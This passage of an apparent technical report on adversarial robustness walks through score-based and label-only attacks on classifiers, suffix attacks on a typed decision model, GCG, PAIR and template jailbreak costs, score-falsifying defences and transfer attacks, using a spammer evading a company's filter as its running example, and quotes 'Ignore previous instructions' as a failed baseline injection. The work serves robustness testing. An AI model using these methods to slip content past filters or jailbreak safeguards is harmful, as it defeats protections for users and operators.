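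2. In each colour channel, shift the whole square up or down at random, as far as the rules on permitted changes allow.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new image if the margin has fallen, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, so early rounds make coarse changes and later rounds refine them. The search starts from an image with random vertical stripes, because the researchers found that convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, are especially sensitive to them. The search stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the image.

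Square Attack makes random changes and uses each query to check whether the margin fell, without estimating a slope or needing to know the size of the drop. An attacker could apply the same idea to the spam filter by replacing a random word with a random substitute and keeping the swap if the spam score fell. Deletion ranking uses its first 40 queries without improving the email, whereas a random search may find a useful swap on its first attempt. The random search may also waste many queries on words like "Tuesday" that probably have little effect on the score.

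### Estimating a gradient from score differences

Someone who can make very small changes to an input can reconstruct the gradient itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did so for images with a two-sided finite difference:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $f$ is a quantity computed from the returned scores, $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel, $e_i$ is a vector that changes only that value, and $h$ is a small step. If raising the value by 0.01 gives a score of 0.9412 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.9388, the estimated slope is $0.0024 / 0.02 = 0.12$.

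Estimating the gradient from confidence scores takes two queries for each value in the image. An image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 values, so one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, whereas a white-box attack could compute it with a single backward pass. Chen's group avoided most of these queries by updating small batches of pixels, starting with a coarse version of the changes and concentrating on the parts of the image that seemed to matter. Their attack was about as effective as a leading white-box attack, but took longer.

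Changing all the values at once, in random directions, is much more economical. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used the estimate

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x + \sigma u_i) - P(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i,$$

where $P$ is the score of the class the attacker wants, each $u_i$ is a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the step. For a small step, the difference in brackets is about $2\sigma\,(\nabla P \cdot u_i)$. Each term of the average is then the random direction multiplied by the slope along it. Directions that raise the score count positively and those that lower it count negatively, and on average the sum equals the true gradient. With few directions the estimate is noisy, but the attack only needs to move roughly the right way.

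Against an ImageNet classifier with inputs of the same size, the attack made the network output the attacker's chosen wrong class for 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. Estimating a single complete gradient one value at a time takes about 46 times as many queries.

The spammer can't use either formula directly, because the filter's interface accepts only text and the smallest possible change is one swap. The difference between the scores before and after a swap is the effect of that swap.

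### Rounded scores

All three methods compare one score with another, so they depend on the interface showing the difference. If the filter rounds its score to two decimals, a swap that lowers the true score from 0.974 to 0.966 leaves the displayed score at 0.97. The spammer sees no change and discards the swap.

All true scores that round to the same figure lie in an interval 0.01 wide, so a change of 0.01 or more always shows. A smaller change shows only if it crosses the edge of an interval. For instance, a fall from 0.9651 to 0.9649 is visible, although it is forty times smaller than the one above. If the starting score is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, a change of 0.002 would show one time in five.

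Rounding affects finite-difference estimates most. In the pixel example, 0.9412 and 0.9388 both round to 0.94, so the estimated slope drops from 0.12 to zero. *ZOO* uses a much smaller step of 0.0001. Applied directly to the rounded score, that step would nearly always give an estimate of zero. In the rare cases where the two scores fell on either side of a rounding boundary, it would give 50 or −50.

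Rounding also hides more when the filter is very confident. Suppose a swap lowers the spam score from 0.999 to 0.996. Both scores appear as 1.00, but the odds of spam have fallen from 999:1 to 249:1. On a logarithmic scale where even odds are zero, that is a drop from 6.9 to 5.5, a fifth of the way to a wrong label. Near 0.5, a change of 0.01 in the score is only about 0.04 on the same scale. Rounding therefore hinders the spammer most at the start of the search and much less once the score begins to fall. The spammer could swap several words between queries to get a visible change. The company doesn't have this problem because it can read its own filter's scores at full precision.

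### Hidden scores and stated confidence

An interface that returns only the label takes away the comparison altogether until the label changes. Ilyas and colleagues worked around this by building a substitute score. They added random noise to an altered image many times and counted how often the label they wanted still came out. An image far inside the region for that label survives most of the noise, while one near the edge survives less of it. The method works, but every point on this substitute scale takes many queries:

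| What the attacker can read | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label alone | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first two rows would be the same for the spam filter because it has only two labels, and their probabilities add up to one. If the spam score is 0.97, the score for legitimate mail must be 0.03.

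Attackers of text models who see only labels usually replace many words until the label flips, then restore as much of the original as they can without flipping it back. Formento and colleagues instead asked the model how sure it was. Their attack requests several guesses at the answer (20 or 6, depending on the task), then asks for a confidence level for each guess on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". It converts these levels into points and uses each label's share of the total as that label's score. In a simple greedy search, the attack then picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps a replacement if the stated confidence in the current label falls.

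They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which classified texts without any fine-tuning. TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, two of the three attacks they compared it with, work backwards from a flipped label. The third, Self-Fool, substitutes words without optimising the choice. As in Yang's study, the success rate counts only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack:

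| Model and task | Stated confidence | SSPAttack | TextHoaxer | Self-Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SST-2 | 19.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Llama, AG News | 30.7% | 26.7% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 45.7% | 29.7% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 17.9% | 14.1% | 16.1% | 3.6% |
| Mistral, AG News | 38.3% | 20.0% | 26.4% | not reported |
| Mistral, StrategyQA | 39.3% | 31.0% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

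Successful attacks also needed fewer queries when they used stated confidence. Against Llama on SST-2, they averaged 26 queries, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer. But when failed attempts are included, SSPAttack used fewer queries on that task, averaging 11 to the new method's 22.

Success rates were highest on StrategyQA, the task the models were worst at. Both models answered only about 60% of its yes-or-no questions correctly before any attack, so many of the correct answers were probably fragile. The main comparison also lacks an attack that reads the true probabilities, which would show how much less effective an attack becomes when it relies on the model's stated confidence instead.

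Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, give some reason to doubt that stated confidence is a good guide to which words to change. They adapted TextFooler to rank words by how much stated confidence fell when each was deleted, and ran it on questions put to Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly to lower confidence rather than cause errors. On average, the ranked attack lowered confidence for 29.3% of questions and changed 22.2% of the answers that were originally correct, compared with 42.5% and 42.0% for random edits. The random edits included deleting words and swapping neighbouring ones, which can damage a question more than replacing words with synonyms, as TextFooler does, so the comparison isn't quite a fair test of the ranking.

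Neither method would work on the company's filter if it has a classification head, because such a model can't generate an answer to a question about its confidence. If the filter does generate text, the spammer would still need to write the prompt, and an email's sender normally controls only the email.

### Rate limits and reusable suffixes

A provider can also limit how many queries each customer sends. At 100 a day, the 140-query attack on five words takes two days, while the exhaustive version takes 38. Price used to limit queries too. Ilyas and colleagues calculated in 2018 that a million-query attack on one commercial image classifier would cost $2,400.

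*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) shows how far this protection has weakened for one new kind of model, the typed decision model. Such a model takes a question with fixed answer options and a piece of content, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Jev, made by TypeSafe, was the first. It answers in about 0.3 seconds, and 2,000 queries on an email, run several at a time, took about two minutes and cost roughly 10 cents.

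TypeSafe doesn't release Jev's parameters, and the attacker in this study sees only the probabilities Jev returns. The attacker can't change the developer's question and may only add up to 32 tokens to the end of the content. To keep the correct answer the same, the added text must not contain words related to the question's subject. When the question was whether an email mentions a machine-learning course, the forbidden words included "machine", "learn" and "course".

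The search resembles Square Attack but is more elaborate. It keeps the 16 best suffixes so far and makes 64 new ones in each round by inserting, deleting, replacing or rearranging words, mostly from a list of about 110. It scores each suffix by the probability Jev gives to the wrong answer. Across nine datasets, this flipped 58 of 180 confident and correct answers (32%) within 2,000 queries each. Ready-made injections such as "Ignore previous instructions" had flipped none in 10,240 tests on emails.

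A small comparison tested how much the scores helped the attack. On three long emails, with 1,500 queries for each, the full search and a simpler search that also used the scores each flipped the model's answer on one email. Random edits made without the scores never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 0.07. Three emails is a very small sample, but the gap is wide.

The attack becomes more serious when one suffix works on many texts. Liu's group scored each candidate by its average effect on ten training documents, then added the best suffix to documents not used in the search. It flipped 114 of 264 (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. The search can take up to 50,000 queries, but the attacker runs it only once and then needs no queries on the target text. Suffixes also transferred between datasets, flipping 18% of documents on average across all 72 pairs. In the best case,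 a suffix found with a question about computer science papers flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets with different questions.

A spammer could exploit this without seeing the score of a delivered email, by buying access to the same model and practising on it. A limit on queries to the company's own service would not help. Changing the form of the question might help, at least for a while. On five of the nine datasets, suffixes that had flipped answers to a yes-or-no question flipped none of the 150 answers when the developer posed the same question as a choice between named options. But a new search aimed at the second form flipped 22 of 60 answers on two of those datasets. Jev's parameters are secret, so the study has no gradient attack to compare with these results.

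### Noisy and misleading scores

Jev's scores vary slightly for the same request, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on attacked emails. Liu and colleagues therefore sent each apparently successful suffix three more times and accepted it only if at least two of those answers flipped. Some defenders add noise like this on purpose. It hides small changes, but an attacker can average it away. The average of $k$ readings has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. With $\sigma = 0.035$, the spammer would need about 98 readings of each version for a true fall of 0.01 to be twice the standard deviation of that difference. Checking all 800 swaps would then take nearly 80,000 queries, while a swap that lowers the score by 0.2 would stand out after one or two readings.

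Noise can also undo the effect of rounding. A filter that rounds to two decimal places always displays a true score of 0.754 as 0.75. If it adds noise before rounding, it might display 0.72 one time and 0.79 the next, and the average of many readings approaches 0.754. A company that adds noise for security may therefore reveal a digit that rounding had hidden.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, return slightly false probabilities instead of adding noise. The defender has full access to the model and computes how its outputs respond to the input, then uses this to choose the false probabilities so that an attacker who follows them heads in the wrong direction. The top label stays the same. The same input always gets the same false probabilities, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker.

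The attackers in the tests saw only scores and had 1,000 queries per image. Without a defence, one version of Square Attack fooled a small image classifier on 99.4% of images. Noise added to the input reduced this to 80.5%, noise added to the outputs to 64.1%, and the new defence to 30.7%. The attacks that still succeeded took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without a defence, evidently because they finished before misleading feedback could do much to stop them. On a larger transformer classifier, an older method of falsifying scores limited the same attack to a 26.7% success rate, compared with 33.8% for the new defence.

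Javeri and colleagues also tried two attacks adapted to such defences. Against the larger classifier, these attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images. Plain Square Attack had reached 33.8% under one of its two limits on image changes, so the adapted versions may not have been very strong.

The method would probably protect a spam filter less well. Javeri's group tested classifiers with 10 and 1,000 classes, which leave many ways to rearrange the probabilities. A spam filter has two labels, so there is only one number to falsify. The paper's formula can then flatten the slope but not change its direction, and it flattens it by raising the reported score of the winning label. With the distortion allowed in the experiments, any true spam score of 0.75 or higher could be reported as 1.00. Below that level, the reported score would fall along with the true one, and the spammer could use it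 to guide the attack. Honest customers would receive the same inflated scores, which matters if they use them to decide which messages a person should check.

Javeri and colleagues did not test attacks that use only the label or attacks that the spammer prepares on a copy of the base model. Both kinds of attack avoid noisy and misleading scores.

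## What gradient attacks cost on large models

Someone who attacks their own copy of a model faces no query limits or falsified scores, but needs enough computing power to run the attack. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GCG took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, and that making a single attack string could take hours even on several GPUs. When they added a penalty for improbable-looking text to GCG's objective, the search could no longer satisfy both goals. They left open whether better text optimisers would change this. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) still said that gradient methods "may be computationally expensive".

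Jain's group set a limit of 513,000 model evaluations, which matches 500 steps with 512 candidate texts and one gradient per step on each of two models ($500 \times 513 \times 2$). An image attack can succeed after a single gradient evaluation, so this limit is between five and six orders of magnitude higher. But only 1,000 of the 513,000 evaluations compute a gradient. The other 512,000 are forward passes that test candidates, which an image attack can avoid because it can move pixels directly along the gradient.

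### The price of one gradient

A forward pass uses nearly every parameter once for each token, and each use takes one multiplication and one addition. For a model with $N$ parameters and an input of $L$ tokens, the cost is therefore about

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2NL$$

floating-point operations, or FLOPs. (This leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add little for short texts.) For the spam filter and a 100-token email, it comes to $2 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 100 = 1.6 \times 10^{12}$, or 1.6 TFLOPs, where a TFLOP is a trillion operations.

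A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, because it does two multiplications for each one in the forward pass. One computes the gradient with respect to the layer's input, and the other the gradient with respect to its weights. Training requires both, but an attack that changes only the email can skip the second, so its backward pass can take little more computation than a forward pass.

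Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, charge the gradient more generously. They count the backward pass as two forward passes and add 50% for ranking the vocabulary, which makes three. Their version of GCG tries 128 candidates per step, so the search part of a step costs

$$(128 + 3) \times 1.6 \approx 210 \text{ TFLOPs}.$$

Computing the gradient accounts for 4.8 of these, or 2.3%, so a tester who tried 128 random swaps instead would save almost nothing and would lose the shortlist of swaps that the gradient provides.

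A score-only search on the same hardware uses the same 1.6 TFLOPs for each email it tries. The 140-query attack on five words would take about as much compute as one GCG step, and a 2,000-query search about as much as 15 steps. A score-only test can therefore use less compute if it tries fewer candidates, but skipping the gradient accounts for very little of the saving.

### From operations to GPU time

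Testers often run GCG for much longer than a few steps. With 500 steps and 512 candidates, attacking one email takes $500 \times 515 \times 1.6 \times 10^{12}$, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. The gradient's share of that compute falls to 0.6%.

We convert this to time and money by assuming a GPU that sustains 100 TFLOPs per second and rents for $2 an hour. The table also includes the cost of fine-tuning the filter with the recipe from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which goes through 20,000 examples three times. Training takes about $6NL$ FLOPs per example because it needs a forward pass and a full backward pass.

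| Work on the 8-billion-parameter filter (100-token emails) | FLOPs | GPU time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on one email, 10 steps of 128 candidates | $2.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 21 seconds | 1 cent |
| GCG on one email, 500 steps of 512 candidates | $4.1 \times 10^{17}$ | 69 minutes | $2.29 |
| Fine-tuning the whole filter | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 48 minutes | $1.60 |

So one long search on one email takes about 1.4 times as much computation as fine-tuning the filter did. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size or the length of the emails, since both amounts of computation grow in proportion to them. Running the long search on 100 emails would take up to 114 GPU-hours and cost about $230, while the short search could cover 137 emails with the computation used for fine-tuning. The company can easily afford either, although it might not want to repeat the long search on a thousand emails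 for every new version.

The assumed speed may be optimistic. Ehghaghi's group needed 3 to 10 GPU-hours, depending on the model, to run ten steps of GCG on 200 harmful requests. If the longest runs were on 8-billion-parameter models and no attack stopped early, their GPU averaged about 14 TFLOPs per second. At that rate, the long search would take about eight hours per email. A test of the filter would run faster than their setup, because the filter only has to return a label. In their setup, the target model wrote a reply after every step and a second model judged whether it was harmful, and writing text one token at a time leaves much of a GPU idle.

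Software can also avoid repeating some of the computation. In a suffix attack, all candidates share the same opening and differ only in their last tokens, so a program can process the opening once and store the intermediate values that attention layers reuse in a key-value cache. The usual implementation copies this cache for every candidate, which fills the memory. In *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) keep one copy and expand it one layer at a time, while still allowing gradients to be computed. Across six attacks and five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this cut running time by about 40% compared with no cache and peak memory by about 50% compared with the usual cache. The attacks remained equally effective.

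Token counts explain the 40%. The average request in their benchmark has 78 tokens, the suffix has 20, and the reply that the attack tries to provoke has 93. Reusing the computation for the request removes 78 of 191 tokens, or 41%. The filter has no such reply to score, so for a 20-token suffix on an 80-token email the saving could approach 80%. It would be much smaller if the spammer could replace ten words anywhere, because the model has to recompute everything after the first changed word. *Scaling Trends* had this problem when it put the hostile tokens at the start of the text, and it ran that attack with only one random seed because it needed so much more compute.

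### Memory

A backward pass needs the intermediate results (activations) from every layer, while a forward pass can discard them as it goes. If the filter has 32 layers and keeps about 100,000 16-bit values per token in each layer, these activations take up roughly 6.4 MB per token, or 0.64 GB for a 100-token email.

Fine-tuning needs more memory. Updating all the weights with Adam, the most common training algorithm, takes about 16 bytes per parameter by the usual accounting. LoRA, the low-rank fine-tuning method that Yang's group used, needs the extra memory only for the small matrices it adds, which are assumed here to have 0.5% as many parameters as the model.

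| Task | Weights | Weight gradients and training state | Activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient for one email | 16 GB | none | 0.6 GB | about 17 GB |
| Low-rank fine-tuning, 8 emails at a time | 16 GB | 0.6 GB | 5 GB | about 22 GB |
| Full fine-tuning, 8 emails at a time | 16 GB | 112 GB | 5 GB | about 133 GB |

A company that fine-tuned the filter on its own hardware, even if it used the low-rank method, has therefore already run larger backward passes than the attack requires. Published experiments support this. Ehghaghi's group ran GCG on models with up to 8 billion parameters on a single 48 GB GPU, and Yang's group attacked a 13-billion-parameter classifier on similar hardware. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) fine-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters using low-rank matrices and 4-bit weights. The paper's main experiment, 67 training runs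 on models of various sizes, took 68 GPU-hours.

Some companies would still have trouble. One that fine-tuned through a supplier's service may never have had the weights. Another may serve the filter in a compressed format that supports only forward passes, so it would have to attack the original version and then check the successful emails on the compressed one. Long inputs are also a problem. At 6.4 MB per token, the activations for a 10,000-token document would take 64 GB, so the complaint about memory in *FlashRT* is more convincing for long documents than for emails. Software can recompute activations instead of storing them, but this takes extra computation.

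### Compute and success in ten models

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured robustness by the work an attacker has to do, as cryptographers do. They plotted a risk-compute curve for each model and attack. The horizontal axis is the average FLOPs spent per request, and the vertical axis is the share of harmful requests for which the attack has obtained a harmful reply. The average FLOPs per request at which the curve reaches 50% gives a single figure for each model and attack. They also report an "average efficiency", but its printed units don't match its formula, so the curve and the 50% figure are easier to interpret.

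They compared GCG with two attacks that don't need the parameters. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, guided by the target's last reply and the judge's verdict. JailBroken wraps the request in randomly chosen templates, such as a role-play or a Base64 encoding. Both need only the target's output, not its confidence scores, so the comparison gives no direct evidence about score-only attacks.

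Each attack had ten steps per request. The results below are for the 200 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, averaged over ten random seeds:

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Template success | TFLOPs to 50%: GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu3-8B, SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
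| Tulu3-8B, DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu3-8B, RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% | 97% | 98% | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 97% | 94% | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

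The four Tulu3 rows show one model at successive stages of its training. SFT trains it on example answers, DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, and RLVR on tasks where a program can check the result. The model was hardest to attack after SFT, and DPO and RLVR then removed part of that protection.

GCG was never more successful than the attacks that need less compute, but ten steps is a very short run. The suffix starts as 20 exclamation marks and GCG replaces one token per step, so at least ten exclamation marks remain when the attack ends. Chen's group was still gaining successes between 100 and 500 steps.

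The judge probably inflated PAIR's results as well. In one of the paper's own examples, the goal was to download pirated files without getting caught. After nine rewrites, the request was for instructions on setting up a torrent client to share open-source software. The judge, which was given the rewritten request but not the original goal, counted the harmless answer as a success.

The totals in TFLOPs also need caution. The 59.3 TFLOPs reported for the Tulu3 base model is less than a third of what a single GCG step takes by the paper's own formula. A call to the judge, which has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens, should take about 32 TFLOPs, yet seven of the nine template totals are lower than that. Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the totals, but the same counting errors affect them.

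### Larger models and costlier passes

The compute GCG needed to reach a 50% attack success rate rose 20-fold from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-7B, while the compute needed for templates rose only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against gradient attacks but poorly against templates. But a larger model takes more compute to run even if it is no harder to attack, so an increase in compute does not by itself show that the model is more robust.

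The largest model is reportedly 15 times the size of the smallest, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute. If only passes through the target used compute, extra steps would account for a factor of 1.3 in the 20-fold increase. But each step also includes the judge, which uses the same amount of compute whatever the target. By the formula, the judge takes up about 70% of the compute in a GCG step on the smallest model and 14% on the largest. With the judge included, the compute per step rises only about fivefold, which leaves a factor of four for extra steps. The search therefore needed between 1.3 and 4 times as many steps. GCG's success rate after ten steps, which doesn't depend on the compute per pass, fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was harder to attack, but nowhere near 20 times harder.

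For templates, the judge accounts for about 90% or more of the cost of each attempt at either model size. The cost per attempt therefore barely changes with size, and the 2.8-fold rise in total cost would mean about 2.5 times as many attempts. Much of the difference between the 20-fold and 2.8-fold rises comes from how much of each step runs on the target model.

### Safety training and transferred suffixes

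Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. This training lowered the success rate of PAIR from 98% to 75% and of the templates from 86% to 83%, but raised that of GCG from 36% to 67%. On JailbreakBench, a second set of 100 requests that partly overlaps with the first, PAIR fell from 96% to 74% and GCG rose from 28% to 63%. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have seen a clear improvement and missed that the model had become easier to attack with gradients.

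Ehghaghi's group suggests that the safety training used hostile prompts in natural language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training. This could explain why the training failed to help against GCG, but not why it made the model worse. Protection also varied by subject. Under templates, breaking the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute on harassment as on cybercrime.

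An attacker can also save computation by searching for suffixes on a small model and using them on a large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this against Qwen3-8B. They identify the small model as an 8-billion-parameter Tulu3 model in their setup but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in their results. The suffixes worked on 99% of HarmBench requests on the small model, but on the target they worked on only 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success on the target rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. A pass through the small model takes a sixteenth of the computation, so even a 15% success rate may be worthwhile for someone with many messages to send.

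An attacker might also care about how many times an attack calls the target model. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues against comparing attacks by FLOPs, because attacks with equal FLOPs can make very different numbers of calls, and outsiders can't count the FLOPs of a closed model. It compares 11 attacks by target calls instead. After five calls to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP, an attack in which a language model explores a tree of rewrites, had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for random perturbation. After 100 calls, random perturbation was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%.

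A company testing its own filter needs to know how much GPU time an attack takes, while a spammer with a customer account has to worry about the number of calls to the filter. GCG would rank very differently on these two measures, because searching on a stolen copy of the filter takes a lot of computation but may require sending only one email to the real one.

### How attack and defence costs grow

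For classifiers like the spam filter, the *Scaling Trends* researchers found that the success rate $\rho$ of an attack rises smoothly with the compute $\kappa$ spent on it, and fitted the relation

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}.$$

The left side is the odds of success, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. If $a$ were 1, doubling the compute would double the odds. There is no budget below which the filter is safe and above which it fails, so a tester learns more from measuring success rates at several budgets than at one.

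Larger Pythia models generally took more rounds to fool, and each round used more compute. The Qwen2.5 models took about the same number of rounds at every size, so attacking a larger one took more compute mainly because each round did. Against the Pythia spam classifiers, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. Pythia models were pretrained on 300 billion tokens, so for a model with 8 billion parameters, the attack would use $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, or about two and a half minutes on the assumed GPU. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

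The compute needed to search for attacks adds up in adversarial training, which repeats the search every round. In each round, *Scaling Trends* attacks 200 examples, using 8 GCG steps at first and up to 64 in later rounds, then trains on 1,000 examples. Without caching, the first round's attacks on the 8-billion-parameter filter would take about 70 times as much compute as that round's training. Jain's group had considered training on optimised attacks computationally infeasible for chat models. *Scaling Trends* did it for classifiers with up to 11.6 billion parameters.

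They also compared how fast the attacker's and defender's compute needs grow. At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute spent on adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling the compute spent on each input, which favours the attacker. But the defender trains the model once, while the attacker must spend compute on each message unless a suffix can be reused. Larger models also shifted the balance towards the defender. The researchers suggest that attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute than defending them, but they are extrapolating from one kind of attack and one kind of defence.

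Canale reanalysed the study's public data to measure how the compute a defender needs depends on model size. The target was to reduce the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack on spam classifiers to 10% or less. Across eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Doubling the model's size therefore raised the compute needed by about 50%. Pretraining compute in this family doubles when model size doubles, so the defender's compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. If the trend continued to 8 billion parameters, defending the filter would take about $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, or roughly eight hours on the assumed GPU.

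The exponent for spam may be too low. The smaller models trained for more rounds against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which probably increased the compute needed to attack them. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but the interval for their exponent, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether this difference in training mattered. Other classification tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49. In Canale's own training runs on other behaviours, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.89 for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, so the spam figure can't be applied to safety training in general.

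The same data include models trained on examples from a random-token search. No model of any size reached the 10% target against GCG on any task, and GCG's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. However, a random-token search is a weak substitute for a search guided by confidence scores, and neither study trained a model on examples from that kind of search.

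## How measured robustness changes with assumed access

The cleanest way to find out what a score-only test misses is to attack the same model twice with the same limit on input changes, once with full access to weights and gradients and once with only confidence scores. Few studies do this. Usually the attack, the search budget or the model also differs, so a gap between the results could have several causes. Image research comes closest, because its testers share standard models and a standard limit on input changes.

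### Image classifiers attacked with and without gradients

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked nine classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image models by how well they withstand a full-access test called AutoAttack. The test set had 5,000 photographs. An attack could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and it succeeded if it changed the predicted label.

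The table compares AutoAttack with Square Attack, the random search that uses only confidence scores. All seven models had undergone adversarial training. The first three received a basic version, and the other four received a more intensive version with more varied training images and extensive pretraining.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack success | Square Attack success | Square as a share of AutoAttack |
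|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 12 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 41% |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 37% |
| WideResNet50 | 69 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 28.01% | 8.90% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 88 | 27.14% | 8.71% | 32% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 25.98% | 8.65% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 25.95% | 8.56% | 33% |

A tester who ran only Square Attack on ResNet18 would have concluded that about 79% of its predictions were safe. AutoAttack leaves 49%.

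Part of that gap may come from a longer score-only search in AutoAttack rather than from its use of gradients. On its own, Square Attack had 1,000 queries per image and a single start. The paper doesn't state AutoAttack's budget, but the standard version runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them works. Three use gradients, and the fourth is Square Attack itself, with up to 5,000 queries.

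Djilani and colleagues also tested whether a bigger budget would improve two other restricted attacks, TREMBA and BASES, which use both queries and substitute models. With four times the budget, TREMBA's success rate on the hardened ResNet50 rose only from 3.56% to 5.24%, and BASES did not improve. They doubled Square Attack's queries only in a test that also allowed changes four times as large, so it isn't clear how much a longer search would narrow the gap under the original limit on the size of changes.

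Square Attack did much better at ranking the models. Its success rates put the seven in the same order as AutoAttack's. Some of the differences are tiny, such as the 0.03 points between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L under AutoAttack, but the order also matches where the differences are large. The score-only test would have been enough for choosing among these models, but not for estimating how often the chosen one would fail.

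### Image attacks prepared on another model

A transfer attack can reorder the models. The attacker alters the image on a surrogate, a model whose parameters are available, and hopes that the result also fools the target. BASES does this with several surrogates at once and uses the target's responses to adjust how much weight each one gets. Djilani and colleagues first gave it ten surrogates with ordinary training, then replaced them with two adversarially trained ones:

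| Target | AutoAttack | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, hardened surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, basic adversarial training | 50.53% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L, heavier recipe | 25.95% | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| Swin-L, heavier recipe | 25.98% | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| ConvNeXtV2 and Swin-L combined | 25.48% | 4.77% | 11.77% |

The combined model merges the outputs of a hardened network and an ordinary one. Of the nine models in the study, it was the hardest to break with AutoAttack but the easiest to break with BASES when the surrogates had ordinary training. Djilani's group suspects that its ordinary network shares weaknesses with those surrogates.

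With hardened surrogates, the differences between the four targets almost disappear, and BASES succeeds on about 12% of images for each. AutoAttack, however, breaks ResNet18 about twice as often as the others. The attacker also has to guess which kind of surrogate to use. Against an undefended ResNet50, switching to hardened surrogates cut the success rate of BASES from 81.08% to 17.94%.

To find out why, the researchers compared gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of hardened targets were closer in direction to those of hardened surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. A spammer who practises on a public base model faces the same problem, because fine-tuning or adversarial training may have made the company's filter behave differently from that model. If emails developed on the base model fail to fool the filter, the tester may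 have chosen the wrong surrogate.

### Chat models with a hidden or a known defence

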